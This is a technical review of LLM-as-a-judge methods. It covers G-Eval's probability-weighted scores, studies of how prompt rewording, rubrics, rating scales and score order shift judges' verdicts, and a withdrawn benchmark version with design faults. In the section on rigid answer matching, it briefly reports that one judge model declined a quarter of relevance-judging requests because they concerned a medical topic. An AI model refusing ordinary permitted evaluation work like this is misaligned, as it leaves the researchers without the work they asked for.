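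Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains that the company's models can return token probabilities through its cloud platform, Vertex AI. Access through its separate Gemini interface is less certain, because a developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* got an error there with Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to *G-Eval Explained for Chain-of-Thought LLM Evaluation*, a guide by the evaluation software vendor Galileo, Anthropic's Claude does not return token probabilities, so Claude users have to sample instead.

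### Scores missing from the list

Commercial services return only the most probable tokens at each position, usually at most 5 or 20. This list may omit some possible scores and include tokens that are not scores. Thelwall and Yang, who had five tokens, count a missing score as having probability 0 and rescale the others to add up to 1. In their example, the list contains a 4 with probability 0.3, a 3 and a 2 with 0.1 each, and two formatting marks. The probabilities of the three scores add up to 0.5, so the rescaled probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the mean score is 3.4.

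The missing 1 can cause only a small error, because a token outside the list can't be more probable than the last one on it, which has a probability of 0.001 here. Even if the 1 were that probable, the mean would fall only to about 3.395. The problem is more serious on a scale of 0 to 100, where a list of 20 tokens leaves out at least 81 possible scores.

Rescaling can also hide a failure, as it did with the open models whose prompt lacked a final space. A program should record the total probability of the valid scores before rescaling and flag a text when the total is low. Replacing a missing answer with the lowest score, as Wang and colleagues did, makes a formatting error look like a very bad text.

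### What current G-Eval software calculates

Several evaluation tools offer a metric called G-Eval, but they don't always calculate the same thing. Opik, from the company Comet, requests the 20 most probable tokens and takes a weighted average on a scale of 0 to 10, then divides it by 10. According to Opik's documentation, the default judge is GPT-5 nano, and scores can vary between models because newer GPT-5 models may not provide probabilities. OpenAI says GPT-5 nano can't provide them, so a user who keeps the default probably gets an unweighted score.

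Kiln, another tool, avoids this confusion by using two names in its source code: "G-Eval" when it weights scores by token probabilities and "LLM as Judge" when it uses the score the model writes. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the weighting as an optional last step of G-Eval. A reported G-Eval score is hard to interpret unless the user also states which judge was used, its reasoning setting and how the program read the score.

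Some researchers still follow the original sampling procedure. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) estimates each score distribution from 20 runs of Gemma 3 27B at temperature 1. Gemma's weights are public, so if the judge answered with a score alone, a single run would have given the exact probabilities, with no sampling error.

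### The cost of sampling

With GPT-6 Astra, repeated sampling is the only way to estimate the distribution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If each request has 1,000 tokens and the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning and answer, one score costs 1 cent for input and 2.5 cents for output.

At that rate, scoring SummEval's 1,600 summaries once on each of four criteria would cost $224. Taking five samples per score would cost $1,120, and taking 20, as G-Eval does, would cost $4,480. Reusing the stored prompt can lower the input cost, but output makes up 71% of the total. At the same prices, a model that answered in one token and returned its probabilities would cost about $64 for the whole dataset.

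## How rewording the same request changes verdicts

Two researchers who want the same judgement rarely word the request the same way. One might ask a judge to rate the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, while the other asks how coherent the summary is, from 1 to 5. If the judge gives the same summaries different scores for the two wordings, the researchers' results are not comparable, even though neither made a mistake.

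One way to measure the effect of rewording a prompt is to score the same texts with both wordings and count the changes. Some scores would change even without the rewording, because a judge can give different scores when an identical prompt is repeated. This happens even at temperature 0, since commercial services do not always process the same request in the same way. If a judge changes 20% of its scores after a rewording and also changes 20% when it gets the same prompt again, the test has found no effect of wording.

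### Subtracting the judge's disagreement with itself

Bellibatlu (2026), in *JudgeSense*, a benchmark of sensitivity to wording, makes this correction by subtracting one rate of agreement from another:

change in agreement = agreement across two wordings − agreement on an identical repeat

Both rates are the share of items that get exactly the same verdict twice. A negative result means rewording the request reduces agreement more than repeating it does.

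Rewording the request changed about one in five of the coherence scores that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to 250 SummEval summaries. Agreement was 0.792 across wordings and 0.998 when the same wording was repeated, a difference of 0.206 (95% confidence interval 0.154 to 0.258). Random variation explains almost none of the change.

The size of the loss depends on how far the wording shifts the judge's score distribution. Suppose a judge gives score k the probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other. The chance that the two wordings produce the same score is the sum of pₖ × qₖ over all scores. The chance that a repeat produces the same score is the sum of pₖ² for one wording and the sum of qₖ² for the other. Subtracting the average of the two repeat figures from the first sum gives

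expected change = −½ × [(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …]

If a judge chooses between two verdicts with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under one wording and 0.5 and 0.5 under the other, the expected change in agreement is −½ × (0.3² + 0.3²) = −0.09. Calculating the agreement rates directly gives the same result. Agreement across wordings is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50. Agreement between repeated runs of the same wording is 0.68 for the first wording and 0.50 for the second, an average of 0.59, and 0.50 − 0.59 = −0.09.

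The expected change is never positive because the formula contains only squares, and it is zero only if both wordings produce identical distributions. Almost any rewording will shift the probabilities slightly, so a large enough experiment will nearly always find a loss. Bellibatlu therefore also tests whether each loss exceeds 0.02, the smallest loss treated as practically important. That threshold was set after the first judge's results came in, so it is reasonable but not fully independent of those results.

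### Losses on four tasks

The benchmark has 880 items: 250 statements to check for factual accuracy, 250 summaries to rate for coherence, 250 pairs of passages to compare for relevance to a search about COVID-19, and 130 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench. Each task has five short wordings, and each item appears with two of them. The wordings differ only slightly, as in "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" For the two pairwise tasks, the judges see every pair in both orders.

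Bellibatlu ran 25 judges from eight developers, all at temperature 0 except Claude Opus 4.7, which does not accept a temperature setting. The average losses were:

| Task | Possible answers | Judges in average | Average loss | Standard error | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Factuality | Yes or no | 24 | 0.057 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | 0.012 | No |
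| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | 0.010 | No |

The standard errors are calculated with the judges grouped by developer. Seven of the 25 judges come from Alibaba, and models from one company often share training data and methods, so their results are not fully independent evidence. Grouping made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times as large. Without it, all four losses would have been clearly above 0.02. With it, the loss on the preference task narrowly misses this standard, because its p-value of 0.042 would be significant in a single test but not after correcting for four tests.

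Coherence loses about three times as much agreement as factuality when the request is reworded, but much of that difference arises because coherence has five possible scores and factuality has two, which leaves more room for verdicts to change. When Bellibatlu merged scores of 1 to 3 into "low" and 4 and 5 into "high", the loss for coherence fell from 0.181 to 0.074, about 1.3 times the loss for factuality. Dividing the scale elsewhere would give a different figure. Many of the changes on the full scale also appear to be small. Gemma 4 31B gave the same score under both wordings for only 84.8% of summaries, but its agreement was 0.94 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

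Two-way answers can also hide the effect of a rewording. If a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55, a judge at temperature 0 answers yes both times. The small loss for relevance may therefore mean that judges compare passages reliably, or that a choice between A and B is too coarse to show the change.

### Why a noisy judge can look stable

Subtracting the repeat figure can hide most of a rewording's effect when the judge's answers are sampled at random. Suppose a judge assigns probability 0.6 to a score of 3 and 0.4 to a score of 4, and a rewording swaps these probabilities. At temperature 0, the judge always answers 3 to one wording and 4 to the other, so the loss on this text is 1. At temperature 1, the loss is ½ × (0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04, although the rewording changes the judge's underlying probabilities by the same amount.

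Some judges in the benchmark were noisy even at temperature 0. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence score on only 63.0% of repeats and 62.8% of rewordings, for a loss of 0.002. Llama 3.1 8B never changed a score on a repeat and agreed across wordings 66.8% of the time, for a loss of 0.332. DeepSeek changed its scores more often than Llama did, even though its much smaller loss makes it look more stable.

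For this reason, the averages exclude any judge-task pair with repeat agreement below 0.90. The rule removes 11 of the 98 results, six of them for coherence. Including them would lower the coherence loss to 0.158 and change the other averages by no more than 0.005.

The software around a judge can have the same effect. Bellibatlu reran Haiku through an agent program that sends 50 items at a time and does not let the user set the temperature. On coherence, repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684, while the loss shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. Haiku had become less reliable even though its loss was smaller, so the loss is informative only alongside repeat agreement.

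### Model size and the missing OpenAI judges

Losses on coherence vary widely by judge, from 0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. Size does not reliably explain these differences. Among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the losses were 0.060, 0.042 and 0.044 for factuality and 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036 for relevance. The two smaller models were too noisy on coherence for a fair comparison, so the evidence from this family is limited. Llama 3.3 70B had smaller losses than Llama 3.1 8B on all four tasks, but it is also a newer version.

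None of the 25 judges comes from OpenAI, the company whose models researchers have used most often as judges. Bellibatlu could reach the GPT models only through subscription software with unknown settings, and left them out to avoid mixing two ways of measuring. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models were too slow on the free service available.

### The withdrawn versions

The first version of the benchmark, from April 2026, included GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini among its nine judges. Because of faults in its design, it reported that all nine changed about 37% of their factuality verdicts after a rewording and that eight were perfectly consistent on relevance and preference.

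One of the five factuality wordings asked whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of "yes" in the other four. A judge that answered both versions correctly therefore counted as disagreeing with itself. Four of the ten possible pairs of wordings include the reversed one, so a perfectly consistent judge would score 0.60 if all pairs were equally common. All nine judges scored almost exactly 0.60. Removing six pairs that GPT-4o-mini had marked as not equivalent raised the score only to 0.63.

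For relevance and preference, the correct choice always came first, and eight of the nine judges answered A every time. The first version noted both problems but still included the scores.

It also didn't measure how often scores change when the same prompt is run again, so its figures include that variation. It reported that rewording changed 8.5% of GPT-4o's coherence scores and 61.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. In the rebuilt benchmark, 31.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores change, and rerunning the same prompt accounts for only 1.4 percentage points of that. There is no replacement figure for GPT-4o.

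Another superseded version used three judges, all from Anthropic. It concluded that wording did not affect verdicts on factuality and that the task matters more than the choice of judge. Bellibatlu withdrew both claims after testing 25 judges, because the results from the original three mainly reflected how similar one company's models are.

The rebuilding introduced further mistakes, which Bellibatlu found by checking how well a program with no understanding could do. At one stage, the pair of wordings alternated in step with the correct answer and so revealed it. In the final benchmark, always choosing the longer text is right 48.2% of the time for relevance and 50.8% for preference, which is close to chance. No independent reader has checked that the two wordings in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing.

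### Tests with GPT judges

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B and three other judges at a temperature near 0. Claude 3 Opus reworded each judging prompt four times. The researchers treated the original and its four rewordings as five raters and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. The loss of agreement from rewording is how far this kappa falls below the kappa for repeated identical prompts.

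| Task | GPT-4o, kappa | GPT-4o, loss | gpt-oss-120B, kappa | gpt-oss-120B, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply understandable? (yes/no) | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Is the reply interesting? (yes/no) | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Is the reply specific? (yes/no) | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Is the reply good overall? (yes/no) | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Correctness of an answer (1–5) | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
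| Support from the evidence (1–5) | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| General quality (1–10) | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Same content as a reference (1–5) | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Rewording hardly affected gpt-oss-120B when it checked answers against a known correct one, but its verdicts on whether a reply was interesting agreed across wordings only slightly better than chance. These losses are not directly comparable with those in Bellibatlu's benchmark, because kappa corrects for chance and the rewordings here are much freer. In one pair of prompts, the judge decides whether a reply is understandable under the original wording and whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend" under the new one. A difficult but understandable reply could reasonably pass the first test and fail the second. People rated how closely the evaluations requested by paired prompts matched, and the average was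 76 out of 100, so differences in meaning may account for part of the lost agreement.

Subasic and colleagues conclude that judges are far more sensitive to wording than people are. Ten freelancers who followed the same reworded instructions had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. The judges averaged 0.40 in the results by task, though the paper's text gives 0.24. However, the human figures are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, whereas kappa normally runs from −1 to 1. If the judges' figures are on the usual scale, the comparable human kappa is about 0.60, so people would still be more consistent, but by a smaller margin.

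The paper also includes GPT-5.1, but only to compare its scores with GPT-4o's. The kappa between the two models was 0.82 on objective tasks and 0.25 on summaries. Because this measures agreement between models, it doesn't show how much GPT-5.1's own verdicts depend on the prompt, although Subasic and colleagues take it as a sign that newer models are sensitive to wording too.

In a smaller experiment, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as judges on ten questions. Each judge chose between two answers to each question, 20 times with each of two prompts. The majority verdict changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 judge-question pairs. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

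Yagubyan did not subtract the changes that would occur from simply repeating the same prompt, but other results in the paper allow a rough estimate. The majority of 20 verdicts matched the majority of 50 about 97% of the time, so two separate sets of 20 with the same prompt might disagree in about 6% of cases, or roughly one in 20. Most of the five changes probably come from the prompt, but with so few questions the true rate could be much lower or higher than 25%.

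Single verdicts were much less stable. In the main experiment, at temperature 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's usual choice. At temperature 0, the figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to the way OpenAI's service processes requests, but the order of the two answers was random, so a preference for one position could also explain some of these changes. The answers were close in quality by design, and judges are likely to be more consistent when one is clearly better.

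*A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) measured how the prompt affects a judge's agreement with people, rather than its agreement with itself. Fifteen researchers and 15 language models independently wrote prompts for judging whether a passage was relevant to a search. Removing unusable prompts left 72, half from people and half from models.

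With the model-written prompts, GPT-4o picked the more relevant of two passages 84.9% of the time, with almost no variation between prompts. With the human-written prompts, the average was 57.8%, with a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points. This spread suggests that some prompts failed almost completely while others worked well. If a third of them scored near 0 and the rest near 85%, the average and spread would be about the same. Such failures could come from unreadable answers or from a prompt that made the judge favour one position. Because the prompts were written independently, they also differ in content, so the results are better evidence of the risk of relying on one untested prompt than of the effect of wording alone.

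### Effects on averages and rankings

Rewording a prompt can change individual scores without making the judge agree less with people overall. Subasic and colleagues compared wordings on three human-rated datasets, and the best wording's correlation with the human ratings was at most 0.02 higher than the original's. No wording was best on all three datasets. The wordings evidently lead the judge to misjudge different texts, but about equally often.

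Rewording the prompt can still change how models rank. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models using five wordings. On one dataset, the ranking for general dialogue quality was the same with every wording. For the correctness of answers to reading questions, however, the models' positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third place. Judges were fairly consistent on correctness elsewhere in the study. A likely explanation is that the four models answered these questions almost equally well, so a few changed scores were enough to reorder them.

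Averaging scores from all five wordings raised the correlation with people's scores from 0.42 to 0.54 on one dataset, from 0.47 to 0.55 on another and from 0.49 to 0.54 on the third. Some of this gain may have little to do with wording, because averaging five whole-number scores also breaks ties, as G-Eval's weighted score does. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with five sampled answers to a single prompt.

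Using five wordings also takes five times as many requests, so they trained a small classifier to predict when one wording is enough. They calculate that this reduces the average to 1.99 requests per text. But they applied the classifier's success rate on stable texts to all texts, and on tasks with more than two possible answers, the original wording matched the majority in only 44% of cases. Accounting for that, the average is closer to three requests.

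### The objection about rigid answer matching

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to wording comes from poor scoring. The researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each with 12 wordings. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, when a program compared the probabilities of the permitted answers. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash compared Gemma's written answers with the correct ones.

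The wordings asked for answers in different forms, such as "Option 1" or a letter in brackets, so a program that expects one form can mark a correct answer wrong. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between wordings was 0.30 when the program marked the answers and 0.92 when Gemini did.

A good program can do as well as a model judge. For mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 whether the program or the model judge did the marking. They also had three students mark 600 answers for each benchmark, and the students agreed closely with Gemini. The models' average accuracy was steady across the 12 wordings, but on 27% of questions the students marked the answer correct for some wordings and wrong for others.

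This objection applies to models that answer questions. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions but kept the judge's instructions fixed for each benchmark, and they gave the judge the correct answer. Their experiment therefore did not measure how sensitive the judge itself is to wording. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of Gemini made little difference, but that comparison did not test wording either.

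Rigid matching can still distort a study of judges. Bellibatlu counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement, and two of the five relevance wordings do not require a single-letter answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable answers to 33% of relevance requests in one set of wordings and 12% in the other. It also declined a quarter of all relevance requests, which concerned a medical topic. Its apparent loss of 0.158 on this task is therefore poor evidence about the effect of wording, and Bellibatlu excludes it from the average. On coherence, at most 0.8% of any judge's answers were unreadable, so rigid matching cannot explain the average loss of 0.181.

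## How rubric wording and rating scales shift scores

Unlike rewording a request, changing the rubric, examples or scale changes the judge's task, so its scores should change too. The scores move closer to human ratings only if the new instructions describe what the human raters were looking for. For example, G-Eval's released fluency prompt doesn't match SummEval's human ratings, because it uses a scale of 1 to 3 and the raters used 1 to 5.

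### Criteria, score descriptions and reference answers

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) removed parts of a judging prompt and measured the effect of each removal. The full prompt contained a reference answer that deserved a 5, and a rubric with a criterion and a description of every score from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored responses from BIGGEN-Bench, a benchmark of nine kinds of task with hand-written criteria. Each judge wrote feedback and then a score, five times per response. The table shows how well the average of the five scores correlated with human scores, and how consistent the five scores were.

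| The judge had | GPT-4o, correlation with humans | GPT-4o, alpha across repeats | Llama, correlation with humans | Llama, alpha across repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| Rubric only | 0.638 | 0.921 | 0.581 | 0.824 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.807 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 0.758 |

GPT-4o's result fell by 0.075 without the rubric, by 0.028 without the reference answer, and by 0.179 without both. Each apparently makes up for part of what is lost when the other is missing, perhaps because a judge can work out from a reference answer what a good response should contain. Llama's result fell by more than GPT-4o's in every case.

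GPT-4o's consistency stayed near 0.9 throughout, so checking only whether repeated scores agreed would not have revealed that its correlation with human scores had fallen by more than a quarter.

The descriptions of the middle scores contributed little. The correlation was slightly higher when the rubric described only scores 1 and 5 than when it described all five. Describing the two ends may be enough when the scores between them differ only in degree. A rubric in which a 3 has a special meaning, such as "correct but unsafe", would presumably still need to define it.

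Averaging the five scores also helped. With the full request, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.635 for a single score at temperature 0, 0.647 for the most common of five sampled scores, 0.648 for their median and 0.666 for their mean. The mean has the same advantage as G-Eval's weighted score, but its gain of 0.031 over the single score is less than half of what the rubric added, so averaging does not replace the rubric.

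Writing feedback before the score made almost no difference when the judge had the full request (0.666 with feedback, 0.664 without). The gain was 0.021 without the rubric and 0.065 with neither the rubric nor the reference answer. Similarly, G-Eval's evaluation steps added nothing once the judge had AutoCalibrate's detailed criteria. Reasoning seems to help this kind of judge mostly by filling in missing instructions.

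Scored examples also show a judge the standard, but examples that help one judge can hurt another. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added three scored essays (one good, one middling and one poor) and some background to rubrics for marking school essays. GPT-4o's agreement with human markers rose for every criterion. For word choice in one set of essays, its Kendall correlation rose from 0.452 to 0.554, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.547 to 0.507 with the same additions.

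The number of examples had no consistent effect either. The original rubrics for an overall score included 10 to 18 example essays. Cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's correlation from 0.437 to 0.387 on one set of essays but raised it from 0.629 to 0.644 on another. Only the first set's examples came with explanations of their scores, and Huynh and colleagues suggest that the explanations may matter more than the scores.

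### The numerical scale

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) is the largest comparison of scales and prompts, and it tested ten reasoning models from seven developers. The models rated how positive 501 sentences were and how toxic 521 others were. People had already rated the same sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, with ten raters for each sentiment sentence and 15 for each toxicity sentence.

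The judges used one of four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with two decimal places, or 0 to 100) and one of three prompts. The basic prompt gave a one-line instruction and the scale. The short prompt added three examples, and the long one added a description of each score, scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. The combinations of model, scale and prompt gave 120 designs for each task.

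Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all scores to the 1-to-7 scale and calculated each design's bias, the judge's average score minus the average human score. The average absolute bias was 0.11 points, and only 7% of designs were off by more than 0.3.

Bias alone can be misleading because errors in opposite directions cancel. TextBlob, a program that scores sentiment from a list of words, had a bias of only 0.02, but its scores differed from human sentence ratings by 1.46 points on average. The judges' average error on sentiment was 0.37. The table therefore gives both bias and average error.

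| Scale | Sentiment, size of bias | Sentiment, average error | Toxicity, size of bias | Toxicity, average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

The scale from −3 to 3 worked as well as 1 to 7 for sentiment but made judges overrate toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest the likely reason is that judges treat 0 as neutral. This is right for sentiment, where the middle of the scale means neither positive nor negative. But toxicity has no opposite, so a harmless sentence should get −3. A judge that gives it 0 to mean "no toxicity" has given it the equivalent of 4 out of 7, which the human raters' instructions define as "moderately toxic". A few such scores are enough to produce the bias. If a judge gave 0 instead of −3 to one sentence in ten,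 its average would rise by 0.3.

In the worst case, changing only the scale moved a judge's toxicity bias by 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points and the average was 0.07, so the 0.93 figure mostly reflects one unsuitable scale. Replacing the basic prompt with a fuller one reduced the average size of the toxicity bias from 0.21 to 0.12, but only from 0.14 to 0.11 when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded.

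The finer scales had the lowest errors, but this may not mean better judgement, because coarser scales force more rounding. If the human averages were evenly spread, a judge that knew each one exactly but could give only whole numbers on the 1-to-7 scale would still be off by about 0.25 points on average. One step on the 0-to-100 scale equals only 0.06 points on the 1-to-7 scale, so rounding adds much less error.

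Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, reached a different conclusion about fine scales. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students and models agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on the 0 to 10 scale. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's r, falls if one group scores consistently higher than the other.

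The two results are compatible. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so they varied the range but not the precision. Their human raters also rescored everything on each scale, so changes in agreement could come from the humans as well as the model judges. The best scale differed between benchmarks, which makes 0 to 5 only a reasonable default.

Li and colleagues also compared each judge's own scores across different scales. The scores agreed well for toxicity and sentence similarity, but much less well for chatbot answers and summaries. For the last two tasks, researchers can't safely compare results from different scales just by rescaling the numbers.

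In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, changing the scale moved the bias for toxicity by 0.19 points on average, and changing the model moved it by 0.15. They conclude that the choice of model matters more than scale or prompt, but for toxicity the model mattered more than the scale only when the centred scale was excluded. No model was best everywhere. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 agreed best with people in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale but ranked ninth of ten in two others. Averaging the scores of three judges that used different models, and could also use different prompts and scales, cut the bias by about 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

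### Detailed prompts and leniency

In a second task, the same ten models checked 600 answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. The judges saw the correct answer and had to decide whether Gemini's was right. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested each model with the three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 designs. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the worst design reached 92.7%.

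Judges with the same accuracy can shift a model's score in opposite directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Suppose two judges each make 20 errors on the 600 answers. One accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 4 right ones, for a leniency of 80%. The other accepts 8 wrong answers and rejects 12 right ones, for a leniency of 40%. Both are 96.7% accurate, but the first counts 12 too many answers as correct and the second counts 4 too few.

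Longer prompts made the judges stricter. Leniency was 81.3% with the basic prompt, 73.3% with the short one and 52.4% with the long one. Accuracy hardly changed, at 96.6%, 96.8% and 96.0% respectively.

The error counts explain the drop. Each prompt produced 12,000 verdicts. With the long prompt instead of the basic one, judges accepted fewer wrong answers (249, down from about 330) but rejected more right ones (226, up from about 76), so the long prompt caused more errors than it prevented. The change in leniency looks large because leniency is a share of a few hundred errors, but the two changes together amount to only about 2% of verdicts.

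Length may not be the cause, because the long prompt also sets a stricter standard. It requires the judge to check the reasoning as well as the result, and to mark the whole response false for one critical error, even if the final answer looks plausible. A response that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning should therefore fail. The experiment can't separate the effect of the stricter standard from the effect of the added detail.

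Leniency fell with the long prompt for nine of the ten models. For gpt-oss-120b it dropped from 64.0% to 13.8%. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, for which it rose slightly, from 73.9% to 75.0%. Leniency varied even more between models, from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The Gemini judge may favour answers from a related model, but a test with only one source of answers can't confirm that. Reasoning effort barely affected accuracy or leniency.

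Of the 1,267 errors in the whole experiment, 1,004 came from 47 ambiguous items, on which fewer than 90% of the designs agreed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff settled these items by hand. The judges' accuracy on them averaged 64.4%, ranging from 33.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81.4% for gpt-oss-120b. Two designs that differed only in the model gave different verdicts on 36.5% of these items, compared with 17.5% for designs that differed only in the prompt and 13.5% for designs that differed only in reasoning effort.

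The long prompt raised accuracy on the ambiguous items from 61.8% to 66.3%. It lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 93.6% on another 124 items, where agreement was high but not complete. A strict standard seems to help with doubtful answers but also to cause some good ones to be rejected.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff partly acknowledge a weakness in the accuracy figures. For the other 553 items, they counted a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the designs had produced it. Average accuracy therefore could not have fallen below about 90%, even if the judges had got every ambiguous item wrong. If nearly all the judges made the same mistake, it would count as correct, and a strict judge that caught it would be marked wrong.

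### The order of scores and criteria

A rubric that describes each score is a kind of multiple-choice question, and the position of an option can affect the judge's choice. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open models the same five-point rubrics with the scores listed in ten orders. Each score appeared twice in each position, so a judge unaffected by the order would choose each position 20% of the time.

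On SummEval, Gemma 3 27B chose the description listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first only 11.5%. The smaller gpt-oss-20b chose the first more often than the last (27.8% versus 16.8%), while gpt-oss-120b chose the two almost equally often. An instruction to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

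The bias also varied with the number of scores in the rubric. For five of the six judges, it was weakest with three or five scores and stronger with two or nine. For Gemma 3 27B, it almost doubled between five scores and nine. This is a reason not to write a long list of score descriptions, but it isn't evidence about a scale of 0 to 100 with no descriptions.

Averaging scores over ten orders raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.083, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias. Random orders worked as well as balanced ones, and three orders gave 70% of the benefit of ten. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8% of that benefit, because repeats at temperature 0 are nearly identical and break no ties. Part of the gain from changing the order may come from finer scores rather than removing the bias.

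Ties also make Xu and colleagues' most striking result harder to interpret. When a judge ranked four answers to the same prompt, averaging over orders instead of using the standard order changed the top answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. Even gpt-oss-120b, which has almost no position bias, changed its first choice for 21% to 38% of prompts. Whole-number scores often leave several answers tied for first, so some of these changes probably only broke a tie.

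When one request covers several criteria, their order also affects the scores. Moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score by as much as 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. The average change ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset. G-Eval avoids this order effect by sending a separate request for each criterion.

### Splitting a rubric into yes-or-no checks

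Separate requests matter even more when the rubric is a checklist. Huynh and colleagues used a dataset in which experts had rated responses to detailed instructions, both with an overall score from 1 to 5 and with yes-or-no answers about each requirement. GPT-4o's Kendall correlation with the experts was 0.536 for the overall score. For the yes-or-no questions, it was 0.464 when each question had its own request and 0.167 when they all shared one. Llama's figures, in the same order, were 0.470, 0.445 and 0.166. When given all the questions at once, the judges tended strongly to answer "yes".

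The overall scores and the yes-or-no answers were compared with different human ratings, so the small gap between 0.536 and 0.464 is hard to interpret. The sharp drop when the questions shared a single request is clear, because the questions and the human answers stayed the same.

Checklists can make judges agree more with one another. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, the Spearman correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when a fixed checklist for each question replaced scores on a few broad qualities. The benchmark does not yet compare the judges with human experts, so the higher agreement may reflect shared mistakes.

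*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows that clearer rubric wording can lead judges to a shared reading of the rubric that is no closer to the experts' view. Splitting SummEval's rubric into separate points slightly lowered agreement among five judges, from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.556. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the points that had divided the judges most. Alpha ended 0.069 higher than with the original rubric, but the judges' Kendall correlation with the experts changed by only −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

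Judges also agree with people more when checks have two possible verdicts than when they allow partial credit, according to *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants. It measures agreement with macro F1, which scores how well the judge identifies each kind of verdict and weights rare and common verdicts equally. Judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. *ResearchRubrics* attributes the gap to the ambiguity of partial credit, but some of it would appear anyway, since random guessing scores about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three.

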